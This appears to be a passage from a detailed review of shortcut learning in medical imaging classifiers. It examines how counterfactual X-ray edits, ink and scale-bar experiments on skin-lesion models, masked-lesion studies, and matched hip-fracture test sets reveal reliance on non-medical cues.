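Editing a radiograph can accidentally remove the object being tested. Pérez-García and colleagues wanted X-rays with a chest drain but no pneumothorax, but such images made up only 1% of the collection they were using. Editing with text alone removed the drain along with the pneumothorax, so they added two masks. The edit mask covered the pneumothorax and limited the text's effect to that area. The keep mask covered the drain, where the program restored the original image. A classifier's accuracy fell from 93.3% on ordinary test images to 17.9% on the resulting images. With text-only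 edits, the test could have missed this failure because the drain would have been gone. Pérez-García and colleagues concede that even with masks they can't completely rule out unwanted changes.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such changes occur. SDXL, a general-purpose image generator, was given text prompts to change only the effusion in 1,000 NIH X-rays. The apparent projection changed in 25% of the images and the apparent sex in 32%. With Pérez-García and colleagues' masked method, projection changed in 0.5% and sex in 3%. The classifiers that judged projection and sex are almost never wrong on real X-rays, so most of the difference comes from the edits.

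Masks don't help with editing the projection view, because changing the view affects the whole image. Xing and colleagues therefore replaced the text with a list of separate values.

### Switching the projection while keeping the effusion

Their editor, RadCF, takes four facts about each X-ray: the patient's age and sex, whether there is an effusion, and whether the projection is AP or PA. A causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, shows how these are related. Age affects the chance of an effusion. An effusion affects the projection, because patients with more fluid are less mobile and more likely to have their X-ray taken lying down. All four affect the image.

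The arrows in the graph determine what an edit should change. Adding an effusion may also change the projection, and it did in 307 of 1,500 images when the researchers used the graph to set the projection. Switching the projection should not add or remove fluid, because no arrow points from projection to effusion. To test for a projection shortcut, the researchers therefore switched the projection between AP and PA and kept the other three facts at the patient's own values.

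RadCF first uses the four facts to work out the remainder, the part of the image they don't explain, which should be whatever is peculiar to that patient. It then changes one fact and rebuilds the image from the same remainder. Suppose a brightness value is the sum of 3 for an AP projection or 0 for a PA projection, 2 for an effusion, and a remainder. If an AP image with an effusion has a value of 6, the remainder is 1, so the same patient's PA image should have a value of 0 + 2 + 1 = 3. Instead of simple addition, RadCF uses a neural network that converts a compressed image into noise and back in 200 small steps.

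Xing and colleagues created shortcuts of known strength by selecting NIH images so that projection predicted effusion to different degrees. In the most biased training set, 81.0% of PA images showed an effusion, compared with 0.6% of AP images. This reverses the usual hospital pattern, in which AP projection is associated with serious illness. They trained effusion classifiers on these sets and counted how often the yes-or-no prediction changed when RadCF switched the projection.

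They also compared three remedies, each of which doubled the training set. Upsampling repeats images with rare combinations, such as an AP view with an effusion. Ordinary augmentation crops, rotates, recolours or partly erases images. Counterfactual augmentation adds copies with the projection switched and the diagnosis unchanged.

| Effusion rate in training (AP / PA) | Untreated | Upsampling | Ordinary augmentation | Counterfactuals |
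|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 17.9% | 0.070 | 0.214 | 0.088 | 0.085 |
| 3.8% / 39.7% | 0.253 | 0.307 | 0.263 | 0.101 |
| 0.6% / 81.0% | 0.593 | 0.468 | 0.655 | 0.115 |

With the strongest bias, switching the projection changed 59.3% of the untreated classifier's predictions, but only 11.5% of those from the classifier trained with counterfactuals. Ordinary augmentation didn't help; the rate was 65.5%. This is unsurprising, since rotating an AP image doesn't change its projection or how well that projection predicts effusion. The most biased set contained only 31 AP images with an effusion, so upsampling had few distinct images to repeat.

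The improvement on real X-rays was much smaller. At the strongest bias, the AUC was 0.703 without mitigation, 0.712 with counterfactual training and 0.734 with upsampling. Counterfactual training made the classifier's predictions more stable when RadCF switched the projection, but hardly improved its detection of effusions.

Xing and colleagues also argue that ordinary accuracy measures would have missed the shortcut, but their figures only partly support this. The untreated classifier's AUC on real images fell from 0.841 at the weakest bias to 0.703 at the strongest, which a tester could have noticed. If the test images had been as biased as the strongest training set, ranking them by projection alone would have given an AUC of about 0.96. The much lower score of 0.703 suggests that the test images, or the way the researchers calculated the AUC, removed most of the advantage of using projection.

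### What else the projection edit may have changed

RadCF switched the projection successfully in 99.6% of images but preserved the effusion status in only 72.6%, as measured by a separate classifier. That classifier is imperfect, with an AUC of 0.81 on AP images and 0.86 on PA images. Edits of sex and age provide a rough comparison, since neither should alter the fluid, and they preserved the effusion status in 80.7% and 82.7% of cases. Switching the projection thus seems to disturb the apparent effusion in perhaps another 8 to 10 images in 100. Some of this change may be realistic, because fluid looks different when a patient is lying down.

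However, side effects on the fluid can't explain most of the 59.3%. The same editor changed only 7.0% of predictions when the classifier had trained on the least biased set. In a separate experiment, the rate rose from 11% to 47% across ten levels of increasing bias. The researchers also flipped, shifted and recoloured the images without a generator, and the effect of these changes stayed flat as the bias increased. This is good evidence that the biased classifiers used something that RadCF changes along with the projection.

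AP images in the NIH collection may also have more tubes, different exposure or the printed word "PORTABLE". The editor learned from 100,000 NIH images and may treat all of these as part of an AP image. A biased classifier could use any of them instead of the geometry of the beam, and the test would still record reliance on projection.

The causal graph can't separate the effect of projection from that of accompanying disease because it omits general sickness, which Cooke and colleagues suspect their models track. Very sick patients are more likely to have an AP image, tubes and an enlarged heart. An editor with no separate variable for sickness may attribute all of that to the projection. Xing and colleagues state that their method assumes there are no unrecorded common causes of this kind, that this assumption probably fails in real data, and that images and labels alone can't test it.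 They also drew the graph's arrows by hand instead of deriving them from the data.

They took more care than Cooke and colleagues to avoid training and testing with the same editor, using one version of RadCF to make the training images and another to test the classifiers. This lowers the risk that a classifier merely learned patterns left by one editor, but the two versions are closely related and may leave some of the same patterns. The researchers also used six outside classifiers to assess edits meant to change the effusion. The results agreed closely on which editing method worked best, but estimates of RadCF's success ranged from 32.0% to 47.2%. This check doesn't cover side effects of switching the projection.

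The training images may also still reveal the original projection. The remainder should contain no information about projection, but a simple classifier could still identify the original projection from the remainder with an AUC of 0.967 in the version of the editor that made those images. If a trace of the original projection survived in the finished image, it would predict the diagnosis as well as the projection itself did, because each copy keeps its label. A classifier could learn the trace and keep using it in real X-rays. That might be one reason the AUC barely improved, though the study doesn't test it.

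Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, show that using a causal graph doesn't guarantee that an edit changes only what it should. Their graph for CheXpert has an arrow from effusion to lung size but none in the other direction, so changing the lung size should leave the effusion alone. Changing it still flipped the apparent effusion status in about 31% of images, compared with 56% for a method that ignored the arrows' directions. When they deliberately reversed the arrows in another experiment, on coloured handwritten digits whose true causes were known, the causal method did no better than the worse of two simpler methods.

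An editor's training data can also make two factors impossible to separate. In the brightness example, AP added 3 and an effusion added 2. If the two always occurred together, the training data would contain only their sum of 5, and the editor could just as well learn 4 for AP and 1 for the effusion. Switching that patient to PA would then give a value of 2 instead of 3, removing part of the effusion. RadCF avoided the most severe form of this problem by training on the ordinary NIH collection rather than the deliberately biased sets, but a hospital with only biased data couldn't do the same.

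Ibrahim and colleagues tested this harder case by training their editors on the biased data itself, with sex as the shortcut for effusion. When 95% of the men were healthy and 95% of the women had an effusion, adding causal counterfactuals raised the classifier's AUC on unbiased images from 0.818 to 0.843. When all the men were healthy and all the women had an effusion, adding them raised the AUC only from 0.503 to 0.527, which is still close to chance.

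## Skin cancer classifiers: rulers, ink and the surrounding skin

Skin photographs are easier to edit than radiographs because most suspected cues lie beside the mole, where researchers can add or cover them without touching it. Changing a radiograph's projection, by contrast, affects the whole image, including features that should stay the same. Most of the experiments on skin use dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a lit magnifying lens held against the skin. These experiments give strong evidence that surgical ink and some printed scale bars can change a classifier's diagnosis. The most often repeated claim, about rulers, is harder to trace to a measurement.

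### The ruler story

In 2017, researchers at Stanford published a skin cancer classifier that did as well as board-certified dermatologists in their comparison. Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist on the team, later told The Daily Beast that the classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Dermatologists tend to measure a lesion only when it worries them, so rulers were more common in the pictures of cancer. Later papers often credit the story to *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a commentary Novoa co-wrote on two letters about such systems.

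The news article gives no figures and mentions no test of adding or removing a ruler. The pattern it describes would also appear if the classifier ignored rulers. Suppose 40% of lesions photographed with a ruler are malignant, compared with 20% of those photographed without one. A perfect classifier would call 40% of the first group malignant and 20% of the second, so it too would be "more likely" to diagnose cancer when a ruler was present. Showing that a classifier relies on rulers requires comparing its results for lesions with the same diagnosis, with and without rulers, or adding a ruler to an image and scoring it again.

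The review *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* attributes the story to "one study". Its wording closely follows the news article, including the phrase "if an image had a ruler in it", so the review may be reporting an anecdote from an interview as a research finding.

Weng and colleagues used FastDiME edits to show that a classifier can learn this cue, but they had built the correlation between rulers and cancer into their training data. The interview doesn't establish how much the Stanford classifier relied on the correlation in its own training data.

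### Ink beside the mole

Doctors often mark a suspicious lesion with surgical ink before cutting it out. In *Association between surgical skin markings in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested whether the ink affects Moleanalyzer-pro, a classifier that the German company FotoFinder sells to doctors. They used 130 lesions, 23 of them melanomas (the deadliest form of skin cancer) and 107 nevi (ordinary moles). The classifier scored each lesion without ink, with ink, and in an image cropped to remove most of the background.

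Sensitivity is the share of melanomas the classifier detected, and specificity is the share of harmless moles it classified as harmless. The counts in brackets follow from the percentages.

| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% (22 of 23) | 84.1% (90 of 107) | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% (23 of 23) | 45.8% (49 of 107) | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% (23 of 23) | 97.2% (104 of 107) | 0.993 |

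Ink raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58. The lesions were the same with and without ink, so differences between patients can't explain the increase, although they could explain the ruler result.

The AUC fell much less than the specificity. If ink added the same amount to every lesion's score, the lesions' ranking, and therefore the AUC, would not change, but many moles would cross the cut-off for melanoma. Such a uniform shift probably caused most of the damage. In a clinic where only some lesions have ink, the ranking would worsen more, because an inked mole could score higher than a melanoma without ink.

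The experiment doesn't show why ink had this effect. The classifier may have learned to associate ink with cancer because doctors mark the lesions they find suspicious. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* raises a similar concern about its own photographs, in which doctors might have outlined the thicker melanomas more often. But surgical ink is bluish, like parts of some melanomas, so the classifier may have treated it as part of the lesion. That could happen even if ink had never predicted cancer in the training images.

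The cropped images produced only 3 false alarms, 14 fewer than the images without ink, so something else in the background may also have misled the classifier. However, cropping makes the lesion larger in the frame, and the extra detail could have helped the classifier.

### Not every scale bar is the same cue

Many dermoscopic cameras print a scale bar on the image, and each manufacturer has its own design. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, tested six designs on the same product, again using 107 nevi and 23 melanomas. They digitally placed each bar on all 130 images, changing only the area it covered.

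Without a bar, sensitivity was 87.0%, specificity 87.9% and the AUC 0.953. None of the bars changed sensitivity significantly. Four lowered specificity to between 0% and 43.9%, so the classifier correctly cleared between 0 and 47 of the 107 moles instead of 94. The other two had no significant effect on specificity, so the classifier wasn't just reacting to any object placed on the image.

Two bars also lowered the AUC significantly, to 0.520 and 0.848. At least two of the four that increased false alarms therefore left the ranking largely intact, as would happen if they raised every score by a similar amount. The bar with a specificity of 0% seems to have done more than shift the scores. The classifier must have called all 107 moles malignant and still missed at least one melanoma, because sensitivity was at most 95.7% with any of the bars.

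A classifier could therefore rely on one manufacturer's bar but not on another's. A tester who chose one of the two harmless designs would have concluded that the classifier did not rely on rulers. The difference may come from the training data if one design appeared with more melanomas, perhaps because a specialist clinic used that camera. The bar would then work like a hospital's laterality marker. The difference could also come from the bars' colour, thickness or position, and testing these one at a time would show which mattered.

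Winkler and colleagues recommend leaving scale bars out of images meant for a classifier unless its developers have dealt with the problem. Doing so removes information about a lesion's size, which is useful because melanomas are usually larger than harmless moles. *GraphDerm* (2025) is an attempt to use that information. Its developers added custom rulers and millimetre markers to synthetic dermoscopic images, trained one model to find the ruler and another to estimate the image's scale, and combined physical scale with the picture and patient details. The distance in pixels between evenly spaced tick marks gives the scale.

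This is a reason not to call every response to a ruler a shortcut, but it doesn't change the interpretation of the scale-bar experiment. Using the bars only to measure lesions would not explain why the classifier called all 107 moles malignant.

### Diagnosis with the lesion covered

In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) covered the lesion to find out how much a network could learn from the rest of the image, not just from cues already suspected, such as ink and scale bars. Other researchers did much the same with the lungs in chest X-rays. The team used 2,594 dermoscopic images from the ISIC Archive, a large public collection from many clinics, and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. The networks had to distinguish melanomas from two kinds of harmless growth.

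The researchers removed the medical information in steps and trained new networks at each step. They first blacked out the lesion along its outline, which hid its colours and patterns but left its shape. They then covered it with a black rectangle to hide the irregular border that doctors look for. Finally, to hide the lesion's size as well, they made every rectangle at least 250 by 250 pixels, about 70% of the 299 by 299 image.

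Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, repeated these experiments with the same background in every image. They replaced each pixel outside the lesion with the corresponding pixel of the average training image. The table gives the AUCs from both studies. All the networks were trained on ISIC images. "ISIC" means they were tested on other images from that collection, and "Atlas" means they were tested on the Atlas.

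| What the researchers covered | ISIC, real background | ISIC, uniform background | Atlas, real background | Atlas, uniform background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.863 | 0.815 | 0.835 | 0.771 |
| Lesion, along its outline | 0.773 | 0.727 | 0.723 | 0.690 |
| Lesion, with a rectangle | 0.771 | 0.670 | 0.713 | 0.672 |
| At least a 250-pixel square | 0.711 | 0.598 | 0.715 | 0.641 |

With the large square, the networks still had AUCs of 0.711 on ISIC and 0.715 on the Atlas, keeping 58% and 64% of their margin over chance on whole images. As a check, the researchers trained a network on completely black images, and its AUC was 0.50.

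Bissoto and colleagues point out that these scores exceed the 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists achieved when they could see the lesions. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images, and the choice of images matters a great deal. On the Atlas, a simple medical checklist of seven features already in the collection's records had an AUC of 0.917. The researchers suspect that the Atlas includes many textbook examples because it was made for teaching.

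For lesions the Atlas rates as hard to diagnose, covering the lesion made little difference to the score in any of the tests. The networks still did much better than chance on these lesions, so they may have gained little from the lesion even when it was visible.

The researchers also gave the networks maps from the ISIC dataset showing where experts had found five patterns that dermatologists use, such as streaks and small round globules. A network given only the maps did worse than one given only the skin around the lesion, and adding the maps to the full image didn't help. The maps give a pattern's location but not whether it is regular, so these results don't show that the networks made no use of the lesion. On ISIC, AUC was about 0.09 higher when the lesion was visible than when it was blacked out but its outline remained.

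### What the black square revealed

The large square did not remove quite all the medically useful information, although Bissoto and colleagues concluded that it did. They enlarged the square whenever a lesion was too big for it, so the largest lesions still had larger squares. They also centred the square on the lesion, so its position showed where the lesion lay in the frame, and part of the square was cut off when the lesion was near an edge.

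With the large square on a uniform background, neither the lesion nor any skin is visible, and the images differ only in the square's size and position. The AUC was still 0.598 on ISIC and 0.641 on the Atlas, so the square could account for a good part of the 0.711 and 0.715 in the ordinary version of the test. The smaller rectangle, which follows the lesion's size more closely, gave 0.670 and 0.672 without any skin.

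The networks' features support this reading. In the 2020 study, Bissoto and colleagues picked images with obvious artifacts and found which other images the networks represented most similarly. Networks trained with rectangles grouped the images by the size and position of the lesion. One had apparently grouped images with coloured patches on the skin, even though its input did not show the patches, because the lesions in those images all lay towards the left.

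Lesion size is a crude but real medical sign, whereas position in the frame is not a medical sign and would reflect how a clinic takes its pictures. The boxes reveal both, so the tests can't show how much each contributed. Drawing the same square in the centre of every image would have hidden the position but left some lesions partly uncovered.

Restoring the real background raised the AUC from 0.598 to 0.711 on ISIC and from 0.641 to 0.715 on the Atlas. These gains roughly measure what the background added, and they must come from the surrounding skin, artifacts or acquisition differences.

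### Seven artifacts, none of them a strong cue

To find out which artifacts were responsible, Bissoto and colleagues labelled seven kinds by hand in all 3,466 images: dark corners, hair, the edge of the gel that doctors put under the lens, bubbles in the gel, rulers, ink, and coloured patches stuck to the skin. They expected some to correlate strongly with malignancy, but the correlations were modest for all seven, including rulers and ink.

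They suggest two explanations, which could both be true. The first is that networks may combine many weak cues into a strong one. Suppose an artifact appears in 60% of malignant images and 40% of benign ones. A model that used it alone would have an AUC of 0.60. With seven independent artifacts like this, counting how many an image contained would give an AUC of 0.77.

The researchers think it more likely that the main cue is something they did not label, such as a slight difference between cameras or procedures that people can't see. Their labels can't confirm this, but teams including DeGrave's and Zech's found similar differences between collections of chest X-rays.

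The networks could easily have used the labelled artifacts if they were helpful. Separate networks trained to detect each artifact had AUCs of 0.853 to 0.982 on ISIC images, and 0.713 to 0.979 with 90% of the image covered. The ruler detector's AUC fell from 0.982 on ISIC images to 0.703 on Atlas images, and the ink detector's fell from 0.978 to 0.757. The rulers and ink in the two collections evidently look different, which fits the finding that scale bars differ in their effects. A classifier that learned to associate ISIC's rulers with cancer might not respond to a ruler in the Atlas.

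The names may also be wrong because the cue may be a shape that several features share. When the researchers looked up which images a network trained on ordinary pictures treated as similar, it seemed to respond to oval outlines, which dark corners, gel bubbles, ink circles and the borders of large lesions can all produce. It did not group the images neatly by dark corners or by ink. This is only a hint, because the researchers chose the example images themselves. If it is correct, deleting the dark corners would still leave the cue in many images, in some cases as part of the lesion itself.

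### Trying to make a network forget

Bissoto and colleagues then tried to remove the influence of the seven artifacts with a method called Learning Not To Learn. It works like the coding agent's correction for chest drains, with seven artifacts in place of one. One classifier makes the diagnosis from the network's features, and seven others each try to detect an artifact. The eight classifiers all train to reduce their own errors, but the layers that produce the features train to reduce

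diagnosis error − 0.3 × total artifact-detection error

The minus sign rewards those layers when the artifact detectors fail.

To test the method, the researchers built "trap" sets by selecting images so that the artifacts correlated strongly with one diagnosis in training and with the opposite one in testing. A network that relied on the artifacts would do well in training and fail in testing. They also tested on the Atlas's dermoscopic images and on its clinical images, which are ordinary photographs of the same lesions. The table shows the AUCs.

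| Network | Treatment | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | None | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| ResNet18 | Uniform background | 0.624 | 0.705 | not tested |
| ResNet18 | Learning Not To Learn | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |
| Inceptionv4 | None | 0.526 | 0.785 | 0.634 |
| Inceptionv4 | Uniform background | 0.558 | 0.724 | not tested |
| ResNet152 | Learning Not To Learn | 0.545 | 0.784 | 0.701 |

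For ResNet18, the method raised the AUC on all three tests, but only to 0.514 on the trap test, about the level of guessing. The researchers conclude that existing debiasing methods were not ready to solve the problem. They consider the gain on clinical photographs the most promising result, but the largest gain on those photographs, from 0.634 to 0.701, compares two different network designs. Comparing ResNet18 with and without the method gives a gain of 0.024.

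Erasing the background raised ResNet18's AUC on the trap test from 0.447 to 0.624, a larger gain than the debiasing method produced, so much of the misleading information must have been outside the lesion. Inceptionv4 gained only 0.032, and both networks did worse on the Atlas's dermoscopic images without a background. The researchers point out that hair, bubbles and even rulers often lie on top of the lesion, so erasing the background doesn't remove them.

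They also tried inferring the artifact labels for 25,331 images, applying the penalty at a different depth of the network and adding layers to the artifact detectors, but none of these changes helped. The trap tests cover only the seven labelled artifacts, which the researchers had made far more predictive than they are in the original data. Even complete success on these tests would not have shown that the network had stopped using an unlabelled camera difference, and the network might have come to rely on that difference more.

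### What healthy skin can tell a doctor

Some of the information around a lesion may be medically relevant. Sun damage raises the risk of skin cancer, and doctors compare a suspicious mole with the patient's others. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas* lists as a limitation that its photographs showed little surrounding skin, which made sun damage and other pigmented lesions hard to judge. The surrounding skin may also reveal the patient's age and the part of the body shown. Hair, one of the seven listed artifacts, also varies with age, sex and body site.

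In 2019, Bissoto and colleagues doubted that the surrounding skin contained anything meaningful because the standard medical checklists don't use it. This argument is weak because those checklists describe the lesion, and doctors also consider the patient. By 2020, they had accepted that the surrounding skin might hold legitimate information, and gave this as a reason not to simply discard the background.

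The surrounding skin could explain some of the rise in AUC when the researchers restored the real background around the black square. It could also explain why networks trained on ISIC did about as well on the Atlas with the lesion covered, since sun damage looks much the same in both collections. The 2019 study attributes this to a bias that the two collections share, and the results fit either explanation. Both explanations also fit the drop in AUC on whole ISIC images, from 0.863 to 0.815, when the researchers made the background uniform.

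Medical information in the surrounding skin can't explain the AUCs of 0.598 and 0.641 for a black square on a uniform background, because no skin was visible. It also can't explain the effects of ink and scale bars, because the patient's skin was the same in every version. In the ink experiment, the product diagnosed lesions better when the images were cropped to remove most of the skin, which is evidence against a large medical contribution, at least for that product.

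Comparing lesions from the same patient could separate the effect of the surrounding skin from that of how the picture was taken. Many patients who have a melanoma removed also have harmless moles nearby, and a clinic could photograph both with the same camera on the same day. The surrounding skin would be about equally old and sun-damaged in both pictures. If a network could still pick out the melanoma with both lesions hidden under identical squares, it would probably be using ink, rulers or some other trace of how the doctor took the picture.

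## Hip and knee radiographs: scanner, clinic and patient factors

Matching can test many suspected cues at once if they were recorded. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, used it on a hip fracture classifier. Their data were 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients in the Mount Sinai health system in New York, which had also supplied images for Zech's pneumonia study. The classifier's AUC was 0.78 on ordinary test images and 0.52 when patients with and without fractures were matched on every recorded variable.

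This is good evidence that the classifier relied mostly on who the patients were and how the hospital handled them. It is weaker evidence that the classifier couldn't recognise fractures at all, and it doesn't show how much the scanner contributed by itself.

### What a hip X-ray reveals besides the hip

The researchers collected 19 facts about each X-ray. Five described the patient: age, sex, body-mass index, pain and a recent fall. The other 14 described the hospital's processes, such as the department, the scanner, the date and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

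A network trained on everyday photographs turned each X-ray into 2,048 numbers. The researchers condensed these into ten weighted sums, which kept 68% of the variation between images, and trained a logistic regression on the ten sums for each fact and for fracture. All 20 models did better than chance. These were the AUCs for fracture and the three best-predicted facts:

| Predicted from the image | AUC |
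|---|---|
| Scanner model | 1.00 |
| Scanner manufacturer | 0.98 |
| Priority order | 0.79 |
| Fracture | 0.78 |

The model had to tell only two scanners apart, not all 12, because the researchers kept only the two most common values of such variables. This makes its perfect score for the scanner slightly less impressive. The score for priority is more surprising, because a doctor enters the priority on a form and it isn't visible in the hip. The model was presumably using the scanner, the patient's condition or something else associated with urgent orders.

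Fifteen of the 19 facts were significantly associated with fracture. The process variables alone predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the image model.

*SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper about software for detecting shortcuts, lists "scanner identity predicting hip fracture labels with perfect accuracy" as a known example. This seems to reverse the result, which was that the image predicted the scanner perfectly. If the scanner had predicted fracture perfectly, the process variables, which include the scanner, should have had an AUC close to 1.0.

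### Changing the comparison patients

The test set contained 207 X-rays with a fracture and 5,763 without. Badgeley and colleagues compared the 207 with four different selections from the rest. The first was a similar number of X-rays picked at random, and each of the next three resembled the fracture cases in more ways than the one before.

They measured how similar patients were using Gower's dissimilarity, which gives each variable a difference between 0 and 1 and averages them. For example, if two patients have the same sex (0), were on different scanners (1) and are 10 years apart in a group whose ages span 100 years (0.1), their dissimilarity is 1.1 / 3, or about 0.37. For each fracture X-ray, the program chose the most similar remaining X-ray without a fracture.

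The last two columns below come from the preprint of the same title, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018). The final AUC is 0.52 in its text and 0.53 in a table.

| Comparison X-rays | X-rays in test set | Patients | AUC | Fractures found | False alarms among X-rays without a fracture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5,970 | 2,256 | 0.78 | 74% | 26% |
| Random selection | 416 | 275 | 0.77 | 75% | 23% |
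| Similar age and sex | 405 | 252 | 0.76 | 78% | 34% |
| Similar in all five patient factors | 416 | 217 | 0.67 | 75% | 45% |
| Similar in patient and process factors | 411 | 186 | 0.52 | 74% | 63% |

The random selection shows that shrinking the test set did not lower the AUC. The classifier also found about the same share of fractures each time, because the fracture X-rays were the same. The drop came from false alarms. The classifier flagged 23% of randomly chosen hips without a fracture, but 63% of those whose patients and circumstances resembled the fracture cases.

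This intervention on the dataset changed only how strongly the recorded factors were associated with fracture in the test set. The researchers didn't alter any pixels or retrain the classifier, so each X-ray kept its original score. Badgeley and colleagues describe this as an alternative to obscuring the pixels that identify a scanner. It leaves no pasted edges or generator artifacts, and it works for cues without an outline, such as a patient's age or the texture of a scanner's images. But it can't show where in the image the classifier found the information.

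The matching also doesn't cleanly separate the effects of patient and process factors. Matching on age and sex lowered the AUC by 0.01, adding the other patient factors lowered it by another 0.09, and adding the process factors lowered it by another 0.15. But matching on pain and falls also evened out the fracture rates on the two most common scanners, probably because the hospital sent different kinds of patients to different machines. Part of the 0.09 may therefore be due to the scanner. The scanner's share of the 0.15 is also unknown, because the last step balanced all the process factors together. A test set matched on the scanner alone would have helped isolate its effect.

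### What a near-chance score leaves open

Badgeley and colleagues conclude that the classifier was predicting fracture from the associated factors rather than from signs of the fracture itself. This is probably mostly right, but a classifier that scores near 0.5 can still have a modest ability to detect the fracture itself.

The sample was too small to rule out a weak ability to detect fractures, since the 95% confidence interval for the final AUC was 0.46 to 0.58. That interval may also be too narrow, because the method used to calculate it treats X-rays as independent, and these 411 came from only 186 patients.

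Another reason is that the classifier still responds to a cue that matching has made useless. Suppose a fracture adds 1 unit to the score, and random variation has a standard deviation of 1. The AUC would then be 0.76. If the scanner adds further variation with a standard deviation of 3, equally in patients with and without fractures, the AUC falls to 0.59, even though the fracture still adds 1 unit. Comparing each fracture only with a control from the same scanner would cancel out this variation, but the published AUC compares every fracture with every control.

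In the study's other results, adding image features to the process variables did not change the AUC, but adding them to the patient and process variables together raised it from 0.87 to 0.91. Some of this gain could come from real signs of fracture. Some could also come from the image providing information missing from the records, which did not include the department for about a third of the X-rays.

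Matching can also remove medically useful information. Old and underweight people break their hips more often, and an X-ray may show that their bones are thin. A classifier that responded to thin bones would be using a real sign of risk, and matching on age and body-mass index would remove much of the advantage this gave it. That can't explain the whole drop in AUC, because matching on age and sex barely changed it. In any case, a doctor looking at a hip X-ray wants to know whether the hip is broken, not just whether the patient is at high risk of breaking it.

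The biggest limitation is the classifier itself, and it isn't surprising that it learned more about scanners than about bones. It received only ten numbers per X-ray, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of them. A fracture can be a thin line in a small part of the image, which could easily disappear when a program shrinks the X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, averages each feature over the whole image and keeps ten sums. Only 572 of the 17,587 training images showed a fracture. A program had taken the labels from radiologists' notes, so some of those fractures may not have been visible in the image.

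Badgeley's team also matched the test cases for a better detector, which Gale and colleagues had trained on X-rays from an emergency department in Adelaide. Its AUC was 0.99 with both random and matched controls. Matching therefore doesn't sharply lower every classifier's score, although the Australian records had fewer factors to match on, so some cues may have remained.

The Adelaide detector had twice as many training images, 12% of them with fractures instead of 3%, and more careful labels. A separate network first cropped each X-ray to the hip joint, which the detector then processed at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Any of these advantages could explain the difference, so the comparison doesn't show that cropping solved the problem. Cropping COVID-19 images to the lungs did not solve it.

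### When the doctor already knows about the fall

Recent falls and urgent orders do predict fractures, so a classifier that detects them may still be useful. Badgeley and colleagues argue that the harm depends on who uses the result. A system that works alone can benefit from these cues, but a doctor who combines the classifier's score with the patient's history may count the same fact twice.

For example, suppose a recent fall triples the odds of a fracture. If the classifier has already tripled the estimated odds because the image suggests a fall, and the doctor triples them again, they rise ninefold instead of threefold.

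The researchers simulated this with a formula that treats the image score and the other facts as independent evidence. Combining the image score with patient facts this way gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. With process facts included, the AUCs were 0.90 and 0.91. These losses are small, but the AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so it would not show whether risk estimates were three times too high for everyone who had fallen.

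### Refried beans, beer and the clinic

The hip study started with a real diagnosis and removed the cues, while Hill, Koback and Schilling chose questions that a knee X-ray shouldn't be able to answer. Their networks predicted whether patients avoided refried beans (AUC 0.63) or beer (0.73). According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, they used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of knee arthritis.

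A related paper by the same group suggests one way this could work. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a similar network to identify which clinical center had taken a knee X-ray, and it was right more than 95% of the time. Patients' demographics and outcomes also differed between the centers, and their eating habits could easily differ too.

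The regional difference would have to be fairly large to explain the result for beans by itself. If half the patients came from a clinic where 60% avoid refried beans, and half from one where 34% do, ranking patients by clinic alone would give an AUC of 0.63. More likely, the network combined the clinic with traits such as age, sex, ethnicity or weight, which are also related to diet. Some of these traits affect how a knee looks, so the prediction may have come partly from the patient's body, not only the equipment.

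*AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, published by Dartmouth Health, where Hill and Schilling work, lists differences in X-ray equipment and clinics' site markers among the cues. Hill says the networks could even learn to predict the year of an X-ray. The researchers tried to remove such cues, with only marginal success. Hill says that if you prevent a network from learning one of them, "it will instead learn another it previously ignored".

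Redundant cues would produce this result, but a network retrained after such a correction may also learn cues that the original never used.

An arthritis classifier trained on the same X-rays might depend less on those cues, because it could learn from real signs of disease. Koback and colleagues say only that the clinic could be a shortcut for predicting patients' outcomes.

The bean predictions also came with saliency maps. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a 2026 article on the language people use about AI, calls these maps spurious. Such a map will highlight some part of the knee whatever the model is predicting. If the prediction were a plausible diagnosis, a reader might mistake the same highlighted area for a medical finding.

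### Scoring the cues before training

Researchers can look for risky cues before they train a classifier. One tool for this is G-AUDIT, from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, which several news outlets covered in July and August 2026. It gives two scores to each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the year of the image (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*).

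The first, utility, measures how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis. It is based on mutual information:

utility = uncertainty about the diagnosis − uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known

Suppose half of all lesions are malignant, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a given lesion is malignant. Two cameras each took half the pictures, and 80% of the lesions from one are malignant, compared with 20% from the other. Knowing the camera reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, so the camera's utility is 0.28. The tool also adjusts the score for the number of categories and for chance agreement.

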